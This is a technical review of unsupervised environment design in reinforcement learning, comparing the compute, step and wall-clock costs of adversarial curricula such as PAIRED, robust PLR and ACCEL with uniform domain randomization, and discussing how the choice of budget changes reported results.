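# Compute and sample costs of adversarial curricula compared with uniform randomization

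## Uniform randomization and adversarial curricula explained

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, usually a simulation, and receives a number, the reward, that depends on the outcome. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. In current practice, a neural network turns the agent's observations into a probability for each possible action. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards over one attempt, called an episode. A reward that arrives t steps into the episode is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is slightly below one, so later rewards count less.

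Training alternates between rollouts and policy updates. In a rollout, the agent runs its current policy in the simulator and records what happens. In a policy update, the learning algorithm changes the network's weights so that actions with better-than-average results become more likely. Most research on this subject uses proximal policy optimization (PPO) for the update. PPO limits how far one update can move the policy, which makes it safe to learn from the same batch of experience several times.

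An agent that practises in a single maze tends to learn little beyond that maze, so researchers vary the maze. In a simple grid maze, for example, the agent starts in one cell, must find a goal in another, and sees only the few cells in front of it. The positions of the walls, the start and the goal are free parameters. One complete setting of these parameters is a level, and the set of all possible levels is the level space. The same terms apply to other tasks. In *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026) train simulated four-legged robots on levels that each consist of eight numbers between 0 and 1, which set features such as the slope of the ground, the height of the stairs and the width of the gaps. Even simple tasks can have large level spaces. A grid of ten by ten cells, each either wall or floor, allows 2¹⁰⁰ layouts, or about 10³⁰, not counting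 the possible positions of the start and the goal.

### Training on a fixed distribution

Uniform randomization is the simple way to cope with a space of that size. It draws each training level at random from a fixed distribution, regardless of how the agent is doing. Researchers usually call it domain randomization (DR). The distribution is often uniform but need not be. Gilewicz and colleagues run three versions, one over the full range of terrain, one over easy terrain only, and one that gives each level a random difficulty. These are different baselines, so a curriculum that beats one may lose to another.

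The objective is the maximum expected return over the fixed distribution. If V(π, θ) is the expected return of policy π on level θ, and Λ is the distribution of levels, training looks for the policy that maximizes

E[V(π, θ)], with θ drawn from Λ.

Under uniform randomization, each level counts in proportion to how often it turns up. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and one maze in a thousand has some awkward feature. Failing on every such maze lowers a policy's average return by at most 0.001, and training in practice easily leaves shortfalls that large. Some features also hardly ever turn up. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) point out in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* that walls placed at random seldom line up into corridors, so an agent can see an enormous number of random grids without meeting anything a person would call a maze.

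The paper by Dennis and colleagues founded the field of unsupervised environment design (UED), in which the developer supplies only the space of possible levels and a process called the teacher decides which of them the agent, called the student, trains on. In an adversarial curriculum, the teacher picks or builds levels that score high on some measure of the student's shortcomings, and it keeps adapting as the student improves. Uniform randomization is the simplest case of UED, in which the teacher gives every level the same score.

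### Why regret and not the worst case

The obvious measure for an adversary is the student's return: find the levels where it does worst. That goes wrong quickly, and the repair is to measure regret, the gap between the best return anyone could get on a level and the return the student gets there:

Regret(π, θ) = V(π*, θ) − V(π, θ),

where π* is the best policy for level θ. Say that reaching the goal pays 1, nothing else pays anything, and γ is 0.99. A goal 20 steps away is then worth at most 0.99²⁰, or 0.82. The student below finds it half the time.

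| Maze | Best possible return | Student's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open room, goal 5 steps away, student takes 6 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| Winding corridor, goal 20 steps away | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Goal walled in on every side | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A teacher that minimizes the student's return picks the maze with the walled-in goal, since no return is lower than 0. Every action there looks equally good, so the updates can't improve the student. A teacher that maximizes regret picks the corridor. It skips the impossible maze because even the best possible agent gets 0 there, and it skips the open room because the student has almost mastered it. Once the student can handle the corridor, regret there falls and the teacher picks a harder level, which creates a curriculum.

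Dennis and colleagues observed the failure in a simulated one-legged hopper. The adversary could apply extra force to the joints, up to a limit that the researchers relaxed over the first 300 rounds of training. After that, the return-minimizing adversary drove the agent's reward to zero and kept it there, while the regret-based one left the task feasible. The argument depends on the reward function, however. If the reward function subtracts points for bumping into walls, a clumsy student in the walled-in maze scores lower than one that stands still, so an impossible level has some regret.

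Dennis and colleagues connect these methods to older rules from the theory of decisions under ignorance, where the odds are unknown. They match uniform randomization to Laplace's principle of insufficient reason (treat all outcomes as equally likely), the return-minimizing teacher to Wald's maximin rule (make the worst outcome as good as possible), and the regret-maximizing teacher to Savage's minimax regret. They give two small examples in which the first two rules choose badly. In one, policy A earns 0 on both of two levels, while policy B earns 100 on the first and −1 on the second. Maximin prefers A, which gives up 100 points on the first level to avoid losing 1 on the second. In the other, a policy that succeeds on every level earns 75 on average, while five policies that each fail somewhere average 80 under uniform odds, so Laplace's rule selects one of the five.

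Minimax regret avoids both mistakes under two conditions given by Dennis and colleagues. The gap in reward between success and failure must be larger than the spread within either, and one policy must be able to succeed on every level where success is possible. Any minimax regret policy then succeeds on all those levels too.

### What the guarantee covers

The minimax regret objective is to find the policy whose largest regret over all levels is as small as possible:

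min over π of ( max over θ of Regret(π, θ) ).

The student and teacher play a game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. At a Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing only its own behaviour, the student's policy minimizes its maximum regret across levels. Its regret on any level, including levels it never saw, therefore cannot exceed the minimax value. Training on a fixed distribution of levels does not guarantee this bound.

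The bound holds only if training reaches the equilibrium, which is not guaranteed. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that several agents learning at once may not converge. In *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) call convergence unlikely when both sides are neural networks, because the optimization problem then lacks the curvature that the proofs rely on. They offer an algorithm that provably converges, but to a local equilibrium, where neither side can improve by small steps. In their experiments, they drop some of the proof's assumptions because performance is better without them.

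The bound can also be loose. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes a corridor that ends in a T, with the goal on one side and no clue about which. The reward is 1 for a right guess and −1 for a wrong one, so the student averages 0 where an agent that knew the side would get 1, and its regret stays at 1.0 whatever it learns. Ordinary mazes in the same level space give a reward of 0.9, so regret there never exceeds 0.9. A perfect regret-maximizing teacher ends up sampling each of the two T-mazes half the time and never an ordinary one, so the student might satisfy the guarantee and still be hopeless at ordinary mazes.

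Exact regret can't be computed in most tasks because it requires the best policy for every level, which is what training is meant to find. Some practical methods use an estimate of regret that the teacher can compute from rollouts. Others score levels by learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the student's success rate on the level. Learnability is highest when the student solves the level half the time. The theory therefore supports an idealized procedure, and experiments are needed to determine whether a given implementation gets any of the benefit.

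### Two claims that experiments can check

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two claims that proponents have made for UED, either of which could be true without the other. One is that the student learns faster because it wastes less practice on levels that are too easy or too hard to learn from. The other is that the student becomes more robust, so it can cope with levels it wasn't prepared for.

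One way to test the first is to train one student with uniform randomization and another with an adversarial curriculum, give both the same budget, and compare their scores. Another is to compare how much budget each student needs to reach the same score. The answer depends on what counts toward the budget.

The second requires difficult test levels. Dennis and colleagues drew mazes by hand and ran agents in them without further training. Their regret-based agents solved one maze, named Labyrinth, in 40% of trials and another, named Maze, in 18%, while the agents trained with uniform randomization never solved either. Each figure comes from only ten trials for each of five training runs. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, object that hand-made levels are arbitrary and do not directly test robustness to the worst solvable cases. They propose measuring the conditional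 value at risk (CVaR) of success. To compute it, they sample 10,000 solvable levels, run the agent ten times on each, and average its success on the worst few percent.

Evaluators have to run the agent again on the worst levels before reporting its score on them. Gilewicz and colleagues illustrate why with an example of 2,000 levels, where the agent's true success rate is 0.5 on each level and it makes four attempts per level. If the same attempts are used both to choose the worst quarter of levels and to score them, the measured success rate on those levels is 0.19 instead of 0.5, only because the selection favors levels where the agent happened to fail more often.

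### What there is to pay for

"Cost" can mean at least six things here, and a method may be cheap on one count and expensive on another.

- Environment steps, each one simulated action and its result, are the usual unit of sample cost. An adversarial curriculum spends some of them on scoring rollouts, which estimate how useful a level is without training the student on it. Accounting conventions differ. Gilewicz and colleagues charge scoring rollouts to the budget but not the steps of a second student that one method trains for comparison, so that method simulates twice as much as the rest at nominally equal cost.
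- Policy updates are the rounds of changing the student's weights. With the number of steps fixed, scoring rollouts leave fewer steps for updates. With the number of updates fixed, the scoring is in effect free.
- Wall-clock time is how long the run takes, and it does not simply follow the step count. In a robot-navigation task, Rutherford and colleagues report that a method with three times the environment interactions was roughly twice as slow as their own. In a grid maze, the extra interactions took a negligible amount of time.
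- Hardware changes the exchange rate between the other items. Simulators that run directly on graphics processors have cut training times by factors of hundreds or thousands, according to Rutherford and colleagues, and on such machines extra rollouts can cost much less than the updates do. With a slow simulator, the same rollouts could dominate the bill.
- Tuning runs come before the run that anyone reports. For the navigation task Rutherford and colleagues used 60 to set up their own curriculum, and 90 and 270 for two rivals. They had already tuned PPO under uniform randomization and reused those settings for every method, so all of these runs were an addition.
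- Engineering is the labour of building a level space, a teacher and a simulator fast enough to serve both. Existing UED libraries mostly work with environments written in JAX, a programming library for such hardware, and there are still relatively few of those.

For a developer who wants the curriculum for safety, these items make up a safety tax, also called an alignment tax. *Alignment Tax*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, defines it as the extra developer time, extra compute and lost performance involved in making an AI system aligned, compared with building an unaligned alternative.

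The safety argument for adversarial curricula concerns goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays capable in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that even approximate success at minimax regret rules this out within the level space, while approximate success at maximizing expected return does not. This protection depends on developers using the method. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike observes that alignment taxes, the extra burdens of making a system aligned, hinder adoption even without competition, because weaker models are worth less to customers, expensive development discourages investment, and delay forgoes revenue. If adversarial curricula reached the same competence with less computation, however, a company would have reason to use them even if it had no interest in safety.

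## What one policy update costs under each method

Most of the extra computation in an adversarial curriculum is simulation between policy updates. The natural unit for counting it is the batch, which is the experience collected in one round of rollouts from many copies of the environment running in parallel. In the maze experiments of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, 256 copies run for 128 steps each, so a batch holds 32,768 environment steps. PPO then goes through the batch five times, splitting it into four parts each time, so one policy update consists of 20 small changes to the network's weights. Other papers use batches a quarter of that size, so update counts can't be compared across papers without the batch sizes.

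Uniform randomization has the shortest cycle. The student collects one batch of experience on fresh random levels, then performs one update using every step the simulator computed.

### PAIRED

Dennis and colleagues tested a regret-based method called PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design) on their hand-drawn mazes. PAIRED estimates regret by comparing two students, and it trains a third network, the generator, to build levels on which the two differ.

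1. The generator builds a level. For a maze it places the agent, then the goal, then up to 50 walls, one per action, which makes 52 actions.
2. The protagonist (the student that the developer wants) and the antagonist (a second student) each make several attempts at the level.
3. The program subtracts the protagonist's average return from the antagonist's best return. The difference is the regret estimate.
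4. All three networks go through a policy update. The generator's reward is the regret estimate, so it learns to build levels that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't.

As with exact regret, impossible levels score 0 under PAIRED. For every protagonist update, PAIRED also collects a batch and performs an update of the same size for the antagonist, which the developer discards at the end. This second student doubles both simulation and network training, and training the generator adds more, so each protagonist update takes at least twice as much computation.

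Dennis and colleagues also tried a generator that scanned all 169 cells of the grid and decided whether to put something in each. It needed 169 actions per maze instead of 52, and its students solved mazes with an average path of about 2 steps, against about 15 for the 52-action generator. They think this is probably because an untrained generator of this kind mostly builds impossible mazes, which teach the students nothing and give the generator no regret to learn from. They also tried replacing the antagonist with a population of students. This requires every member to play every level, and it did worse than the original.

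### Prioritized level replay

Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) point out in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* that a generator that learns by trial and error also adapts slowly, because it changes only through gradual updates while the student keeps changing too. Prioritized level replay (PLR) has no generator network. It draws levels from the same random source as uniform randomization, and its teacher records which ones are useful.

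The replay buffer has room for a fixed number of levels, usually between 1,000 and 10,000. For each level, it stores the parameters, a score, and the time when the student last played it. Before each batch, the program takes levels from the buffer with probability p, called the replay rate, and otherwise draws new ones.

Computing the score takes almost no extra compute once the rollout exists. PPO trains a value function alongside the policy to predict the return the student will get from its current situation. A large gap between the prediction and the outcome suggests that the student still has something to learn on that level, and the original PLR uses the average size of this gap as the score. A new level enters the buffer if there is room. Otherwise, it replaces the level with the lowest chance of replay, but only if the new level has a higher score.

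Two things determine a level's chance of replay, its score and how long it has gone unplayed:

P(i) = (1 − ρ) · P_score(i) + ρ · P_stale(i).

The staleness coefficient ρ sets the balance between them. P_score usually depends on rank: the program sorts the buffer by score, gives the level in position n a weight of (1/n)^(1/β), and divides by the sum of all the weights. Low values of the temperature β concentrate play on the top-ranked levels. With 4,000 levels and β = 1, the top level gets 11% of P_score. With β = 0.3, a common setting for mazes, it gets 87% and the runner-up 9%. An advantage of ranking is that changing the scale of the rewards doesn't change the order of the scores, so it has no effect on P_score. The top level rarely stays there for long, because its score falls as the student trains on it and improves.

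P_stale is proportional to the number of episodes since the student last played the level. It is included because scores go out of date as the student changes. A level that looked too easy ten thousand episodes ago may be worth replaying if the student has since forgotten something, and a level with a high old score may now be trivial. Rescoring the whole buffer after every update would fix this, but with the 4,096-level buffer that Abdel Sadek and colleagues use, it would take 16 extra batches of 256 levels per update. Staleness sampling instead refreshes scores during training batches that the student needs anyway, though it leaves many scores out of date.

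The original PLR updates the student on every batch, whether the levels are new or replayed. It scores levels using those same batches, so it uses one batch per update, the same as uniform randomization.

### Robust PLR

This cheap version has a weak guarantee. The student still spends a fraction 1 − p of its training on random levels, and at equilibrium it may give up some performance on rare, difficult levels to do better on those. Jiang and colleagues prove that its worst-case regret can then exceed the minimax value by as much as

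2 · (B⁺ − B⁻) · (1 − p),

where B⁺ and B⁻ are the highest and lowest possible returns. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and p is 0.5, the allowance is 1, which is as large as regret can get, so the guarantee is empty. At p = 0.9 the allowance is 0.2.

Robust PLR solves this by not updating the student on new levels. The student still plays them so that the program can score them, but it trains only on levels from the buffer. At equilibrium the allowance disappears and the student's policy is a minimax regret policy. Robust PLR also replaces the score with a closer approximation of regret. One option averages only the value errors where the outcome exceeded the prediction. The other subtracts the value function's predictions from the highest return the student has achieved on the level. Both use the existing rollout, though neither equals the true regret.

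The guarantee therefore requires more simulation. Each batch is a replay batch with probability p, and only replay batches lead to an update, so an update takes 1/p batches on average. At p = 0.5, this doubles the simulation per update. Raising p reduces the simulation robust PLR needs per update, but the teacher then evaluates fewer new levels. The average number of fresh batches per update falls from two at p = 1/3 to one at p = 1/2 and a quarter at p = 0.8.

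### ACCEL

PLR can only replay levels that random sampling has found. In a large level space, random levels that still challenge the student become rare as it improves, and most scoring rollouts yield no level worth keeping. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) adds a local search in a method called ACCEL (Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels). After the student trains on a batch of replayed levels, ACCEL makes a few random changes to them, such as adding a wall, removing one or moving the goal. The student plays the edited levels without training on them, and those with a high enough score go into the buffer. The method assumes that similar levels have similar regret, so editing a high-regret level is more likely to produce another one than sampling at random. Edits accumulate, and an empty room can become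 an intricate maze after several dozen generations.

Scoring the edited levels takes one more batch per update, so ACCEL needs 1/p + 1 batches. Parker-Holder and colleagues report total step counts that closely match both formulas. Their maze students train for 20,000 updates on batches of 8,192 steps, or 164 million training steps. Robust PLR with p = 0.5 used 327 million steps in all, 2.0 times as many. ACCEL with p = 0.8 used 369 million, or 2.25 times as many, which equals 1/0.8 + 1. On a two-legged walking task, the ratios are 2.04 and 2.16, while the formulas give 2 and 2.11.

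ACCEL can thus use about the same resources per policy update as robust PLR if it has a higher replay rate. It can replay more often because it searches for useful levels largely by editing existing ones, while robust PLR relies on new random levels. When Parker-Holder and colleagues replaced the edited levels with an equal number of random ones, the students solved fewer test mazes, so the benefit came from the editing and not just from scoring more levels. Editing a population of levels also takes far fewer environment steps than evolving a population of agents. POET, an earlier method that does both, needed more than 2,000 times as many steps as ACCEL to reach levels of comparable complexity.

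### How rollout time determines the overhead

Three batches per update don't make training three times as slow, because the update itself takes time and the curriculum doesn't add to that part. Let r be the time for one batch of rollouts, u the time for one policy update, and k the number of batches per update. Uniform randomization takes r + u per update and the curriculum takes kr + u, so the curriculum's relative time is

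(kr + u) / (r + u) = 1 + (k − 1) · f, where f = r / (r + u).

Uniform randomization spends a fraction f of its time on rollouts. The overhead is f times the number of extra batches.

| Method | Batches per update (k) | Relative time if f = 10% | If f = 50% | If f = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform randomization, original PLR | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Robust PLR, p = 0.5 | 2 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
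| ACCEL, p = 0.8 | 2.25 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Robust PLR, p = 0.33, or ACCEL, p = 0.5 | 3 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.8 |

The same method can therefore seem to add almost no compute in one laboratory and a prohibitive amount in another. A detailed physics simulation raises f, while going over each batch more often during the update lowers it. A larger network adds computation to both data collection and learning, because the program runs the network at every simulated step to choose an action and again, several times, to learn from that step.

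PAIRED doesn't fit the formula, because its second student needs updates as well as rollouts. If g is the generator's time, the relative time is (2r + 2u + g) / (r + u), or 2 + g / (r + u). A faster simulator can't bring this ratio below 2 unless the hardware can run both students at once.

### A worked example

Abdel Sadek and colleagues report enough detail to estimate r and u. They set the replay rate to 0.33 for robust PLR, which gives two scoring batches for every training batch, and to 0.5 for ACCEL, which gives one batch of new levels and one of edited levels for every training batch. Both methods thus simulate about three batches per update. All methods trained on the same number of steps, 200 million in two of the three environments, so a curriculum run simulated about 600 million. On one A100 graphics processor (GPU), a run took about 40 minutes with uniform randomization and about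 80 with either curriculum. Writing r and u for the totals over a whole run:

r + u = 40 and 3r + u = 80, so r = 20 and u = 20.

Rollouts and updates took about 20 minutes each, so f was about 50% and tripling the simulation doubled the run time. In the third environment, where the agent collects keys to open chests, training for 400 million steps took 60 minutes, or 110 minutes with three times the simulation. These times give r = 25 minutes for rollouts, u = 35 minutes for updates, and f = 42%.

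These inferences are rough because the published times are approximate and the equations ignore fixed overheads, such as compiling the program and testing the student during training. As a result, u includes any such overhead that all methods share, and r includes the work of maintaining the buffer. The third environment shows that the equations are incomplete, since it had twice as many training steps as the others but a run with uniform randomization took only one and a half times as long.

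By these estimates, Robust PLR with a replay rate of p = 0.8 would need 1.25 batches per update and take about 45 minutes instead of 80. It would also score far fewer new levels. At 256 new levels per scoring batch, a run with p = 0.33 scores about 3.1 million, so a kind of level that turns up once in 100,000 draws would appear about 30 times. With p = 0.8 it would appear about four times. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested training distributions in which the important levels were that rare, and most of the scoring compute then goes to finding them.

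If the methods instead used the same number of simulated steps, a curriculum with k = 3 would make a third as many updates, and its run would take about 27 minutes, compared with 40 for uniform randomization.

The curriculum adds about 40 minutes on one GPU to a run, and all the main experiments together took 1,200 GPU-hours. These amounts are small, but the relative increase in compute matters more to anyone considering the method for a larger system.

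### Measured run times

In the early 2020s, most UED experiments ran the simulator on ordinary processors (CPUs) and the network on a GPU. In *minimax*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2023) present a software library that moves the whole training loop onto the GPU, and they time it against the older code. Each run is 30,000 policy updates on the standard maze task. The library introduced the two parallel variants in the table, which have no counterpart in the older code.

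| Method | Older code (hours) | minimax (hours) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform randomization | 63 | 3 | 20× |
| PAIRED | 426 | 7 | 62× |
| Robust PLR | 119 | 5 | 26× |
| Robust PLR, parallel | – | 3 | 36× |
| ACCEL | 104 | 4 | 24× |
| ACCEL, parallel | – | 3 | 32× |

The paper's headline speed-up of more than 120 times applies only to PAIRED, and it also required replacing the student's memory network with a faster type. The run time fell from 426 hours to about 3. All the other reported speed-ups are between 20 and 62 times.

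Comparing methods within each column is more useful for judging the cost of a curriculum. In the older code, robust PLR took 1.9 times as long as uniform randomization. With p = 0.5, and therefore k = 2, this implies that rollouts made up nearly 90% of the time. The hours for minimax are too heavily rounded for the same calculation, but dividing the older hours by the speed-ups gives about 4.6 hours for robust PLR and 3.2 for uniform randomization. That is a ratio of about 1.45 and a rollout share of about 45%, close to the estimate for the A100 runs. Moving the simulator onto the GPU made everything faster, but it sped up rollouts more than updates, which roughly halved the relative overhead of the curriculum.

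However, rollout time includes more than simulation. The 30,000 updates use 246 million training steps. With 32 copies running, the older simulator runs about 12,000 steps a second, so simulation alone should take under six of the 63 hours, and a faster simulator should save no more than that. The rest must have gone to other work, such as running the network to choose actions, passing data between the CPU and the GPU, and the updates themselves.

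Two results don't match a simple count of batches. ACCEL, with p = 0.8, simulates slightly more per update than robust PLR with p = 0.5, yet it ran faster in both columns, possibly because fresh levels take longer to make than edited ones. The older code builds a random maze by placing one object at a time, and at these settings robust PLR needs four times as many fresh batches per update as ACCEL. PAIRED took nearly seven times as long as uniform randomization in the older code, far more than two students and a generator can explain. In minimax it took only a little over twice as long, so much of its reputation for being slow may come from the implementation.

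### Running the extra rollouts in parallel

The parallel variants use GPU capacity that the standard versions leave idle. Standard robust PLR plays new levels in one batch and replayed levels in another, and if each batch holds only 32 environments, a modern GPU is mostly idle during both. Parallel PLR doubles the number of environments and plays both groups at the same time. Parallel ACCEL triples the number, with a third each for new, replayed and edited levels. Jiang and colleagues report speed-ups of 38% and 33% over the standard versions, which means 28% and 25% less time per run. Both variants take about as long as uniform randomization.

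Parallel ACCEL finishes earlier but simulates more steps, because it always plays three batches, while standard ACCEL at p = 0.8 averages 2.25. A developer could instead use the idle capacity for more training levels. Jiang and colleagues found that raising the number of parallel environments from 32 to 2,048 markedly improved results on test mazes. A scoring rollout that adds nothing to the run time may therefore still take the place of a larger training batch.

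Once the hardware is full, doubling the number of environments doubles the time, and the saving disappears. How soon that happens depends on the simulator. The older maze simulator runs 12,000 steps a second with 32 environments and 16,000 with either 256 or 1,024. The GPU version runs 76,000, 582,000 and about 2 million steps a second with the same numbers of environments. Like the older maze code, much commercial and engineering software runs only on CPUs, so developers who use it can get more speed only by renting more processors. When the work is spread over several GPUs, a shared buffer makes them wait for one another at every scoring step. The library avoids this by giving each GPU a smaller, separate buffer, and in mazes the students did about as well as with a shared one.

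Physical robots offer no such savings. A robot moves in real time, and to score a new terrain, someone has to build it and send the robot across. Replaying a level means building it again. More robots would shorten the wait, but the developer would still pay for each attempt. When people have to grade a task, a scoring rollout likewise takes as much of their time as a training rollout, even though the student learns nothing from it directly. In both cases f is close to 1 and the relative cost is close to k, so the settings that doubled the run time on an A100 would triple the cost. To reduce the cost, the developer can raise the replay rate, at the risk of missing rare levels, or use the original PLR, which trains on every attempt but has the weaker guarantee.

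## How the choice of budget changes the verdict in small tasks

A curriculum that doubles the compute needed for each policy update can still use less compute overall if the student learns more from each update. To test this, researchers give both methods the same budget and compare the trained students on held-out levels. The budget can be a number of updates, steps or hours. The methods use these in different proportions, so matching one leaves the others unequal. This is partly why papers have reached opposite conclusions about very similar mazes.

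### What a comparison can hold equal

Holding policy updates equal gives every student the same number of batches to learn from, so the comparison tests whether the curriculum picks better levels. This budget excludes rollouts used only to score levels, which are robust PLR's extra simulation. Counting only the steps that the student trains on is equivalent when batch sizes match. For PAIRED, that count excludes the antagonist's rollouts and updates.

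If the budget is total environment steps, every step a method simulates counts, whether or not the method trains on it. This budget is the natural choice when running the environment is the bottleneck, as with a slow simulator or a physical robot. Uniform randomization and the original PLR train on every step they simulate, so they keep all their updates, while Robust PLR, ACCEL and PAIRED lose at least half of theirs.

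Wall-clock time usually falls between these two rules, but it depends on the hardware and the code. In the 2021 experiments on robust PLR, Jiang and colleagues needed about 40 hours to train on 250 million maze steps with uniform randomization and about 100 hours with either version of PLR. In a car-racing task, all three methods took about 18 hours. An equal-time rule would have given uniform randomization about 2.5 times as many steps as PLR in the mazes and about the same number in the racing task.

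Tuning runs almost never count toward the budget. Uniform randomization has few settings beyond the choice of distribution, while PLR adds a replay rate, a buffer size, a temperature, a staleness coefficient and a scoring rule. Jiang and colleagues considered two replay rates, three buffer sizes, two temperatures and two scoring rules for the mazes. Trying every combination three times would take 72 runs, compared with the ten they report for each method. Leaving tuning out of the budget favours the method with the most settings.

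The table shows how many policy updates the student gets under each rule when uniform randomization gets 30,000. It assumes batches of 8,192 steps and replay rates of 0.5 for robust PLR and 0.8 for ACCEL. The time row scales the run times that *JaxUED* (Coward, Beukman and Foerster, 2024) reports for one A40 GPU.

| Held equal | Uniform randomization | Original PLR | Robust PLR | ACCEL | PAIRED |
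|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy updates or student steps | 30,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Wall-clock time (1.5 hours) | 30,000 | 30,000 | 22,500 | 20,000 | 13,200 |
| All environment steps (246 million) | 30,000 | 30,000 | 15,000 | 13,300 | 15,000 |

ACCEL's student can thus get more than twice as much training under one rule as under another.

### The original claims for PAIRED, robust PLR and ACCEL

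PAIRED's results looked decisive in 2020, when its students sometimes solved hand-drawn mazes that students trained with uniform randomization never solved. Dennis and colleagues do not describe a shared step budget, though Jiang and colleagues later put PAIRED's training at 3 billion steps.

The two methods also trained agents on different mazes. PAIRED's generator could place up to 50 walls, while uniform randomization, according to Jiang and colleagues, had a limit of 25. When they gave both methods 50 walls, PAIRED did worse than uniform randomization. With that many walls, random mazes already contain enough structure to learn from. After about 500 million steps, uniform randomization and all the replay-based methods solved nearly all of the test mazes.

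Jiang and colleagues therefore ran their main maze comparison with a limit of 25, where the methods still differed. They trained ten students per method and tested each 100 times on eight kinds of maze. After 250 million steps, the average test return was 0.6 for robust PLR, 0.5 for the original PLR, 0.4 for uniform randomization and 0.2 for PAIRED. By then, robust PLR had made only half as many updates as uniform randomization. When they trained it for 500 million steps, which equalized the updates, it reached 0.7. They report a statistically significant advantage over uniform randomization in this second comparison.

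Robust PLR won more clearly in car racing on the stricter budget. The student drives from camera-like images, and the teacher shapes each track by placing up to 12 points that a closed curve follows. The test tracks were copies of 20 Formula One circuits, which are too intricate to describe with 12 points. After 5 million training steps, robust PLR averaged a return of 534, against 408 for the original PLR and 341 for uniform randomization, although it had made half as many updates as either. PAIRED averaged 19. Its generator found tracks that happened to suit the antagonist, and the protagonist eventually couldn't drive even simple ones.

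*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* compares ACCEL with other methods after equal numbers of updates, so that the comparison reflects the effect of the curriculum. After 20,000 updates on mazes with up to 60 walls, students trained with uniform randomization succeeded in 62% of attempts on 12 kinds of test maze, compared with 71% for robust PLR and 88% for ACCEL. On a maze of 51 by 51 cells, far larger than any in training, ACCEL's students succeeded 53% of the time and robust PLR's 25%, while the other methods failed. Each figure is an average over five training runs.

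The gap between ACCEL and robust PLR doesn't depend much on the choice of budget, because both methods used a similar number of simulated steps. Uniform randomization used only about half as many, so ACCEL's 26-point lead over it might shrink at equal steps, but we don't know by how much.

The same uncertainty affects the results in BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot that crosses stumps, pits, stairs and rough ground. After 30,000 updates, the average return across six test terrains was 61 for uniform randomization, 103 for robust PLR and 141 for ACCEL, with ten runs per method. A return of 300 counts as solving a terrain. The batch sizes imply that uniform randomization used 0.96 billion steps, while the paper lists 1.96 billion for robust PLR and 2.07 billion for ACCEL. ACCEL's score rose to 203 when it started from easy terrain instead of the full range. Gilewicz and colleagues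 later tested how much of the benefit comes from an easy start, using controls on four-legged robots.

| Task | Budget held equal | Uniform randomization | Robust PLR | ACCEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes, 25 walls (2021), return | All steps | 0.4 | 0.6 | – |
| Mazes, 25 walls (2021), return | Updates | 0.4 | 0.7 | – |
| Car racing (2021), return | All steps | 341 | 534 | – |
| Mazes, 60 walls (2022), solve rate | Updates | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
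| BipedalWalker (2022), return | Updates | 61 | 103 | 141 |

Parker-Holder and colleagues report that ACCEL used less than 0.05% of POET's environment interactions, a saving of more than 2,000-fold. Elsewhere in the paper they give less than 0.5%, which would make the saving more than 200-fold.

Both factors are very large, but they measure how efficiently each method produces hard levels. POET trains a separate specialist for each terrain, while ACCEL trains one student for all of them. On six extreme terrains that POET had created and solved, ACCEL's students succeeded in at most 3% of attempts on five and 12% on the sixth. The comparison shows that a curriculum doesn't need a population of agents, but it includes no students trained with uniform randomization, so it can't show that ACCEL is more efficient than training on random levels.

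### JaxUED's count of every step

In their 2023 paper on the minimax library, Jiang and colleagues trained each method on mazes for 30,000 policy updates and reported solve rates of 0.55 for uniform randomization, 0.82 for robust PLR and 0.83 for ACCEL. The parallel version of robust PLR scored 0.80 and took about as long to train as uniform randomization, so the curriculum also did better when compared on training time.

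JaxUED, a software library released in March 2024, includes another set of implementations of the same methods. Coward and colleagues tested them on the maze suite from the minimax library but changed the accounting. They set a budget of exactly 245.76 million environment steps, which is what uniform randomization uses in 30,000 updates with 32 parallel environments and 256 steps in each. The count for each method works as follows:

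- Uniform randomization: 256 × 32 × the number of updates.
- PLR, robust PLR and ACCEL: 256 × 32 × the number of batches, whether these contain new, replayed or edited levels, and whether or not the student trains on them.
- PAIRED: 256 × 32 × the number of updates × 2, because there are two students.

The budget doesn't count the actions the generator takes to build mazes. The generator places up to 60 walls for every 512 steps the two students take, so this omits roughly 10% of PAIRED's simulated actions.

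The table gives the solve rates, with the standard deviation across ten training runs. The update counts and ACCEL's step total are estimates from the settings.

| Method | Steps simulated (millions) | Policy updates | Solve rate, up to 60 walls | Solve rate, up to 25 walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform randomization | 246 | 30,000 | 0.69 ± 0.05 | 0.54 ± 0.12 |
| Original PLR | 246 | 30,000 | 0.72 ± 0.08 | 0.47 ± 0.11 |
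| Robust PLR | 246 | 15,000 | 0.66 ± 0.09 | 0.46 ± 0.09 |
| ACCEL | about 440 | 24,000 | 0.72 ± 0.05 | – |
| PAIRED | 492 | 30,000 | 0.61 ± 0.16 | 0.17 ± 0.16 |

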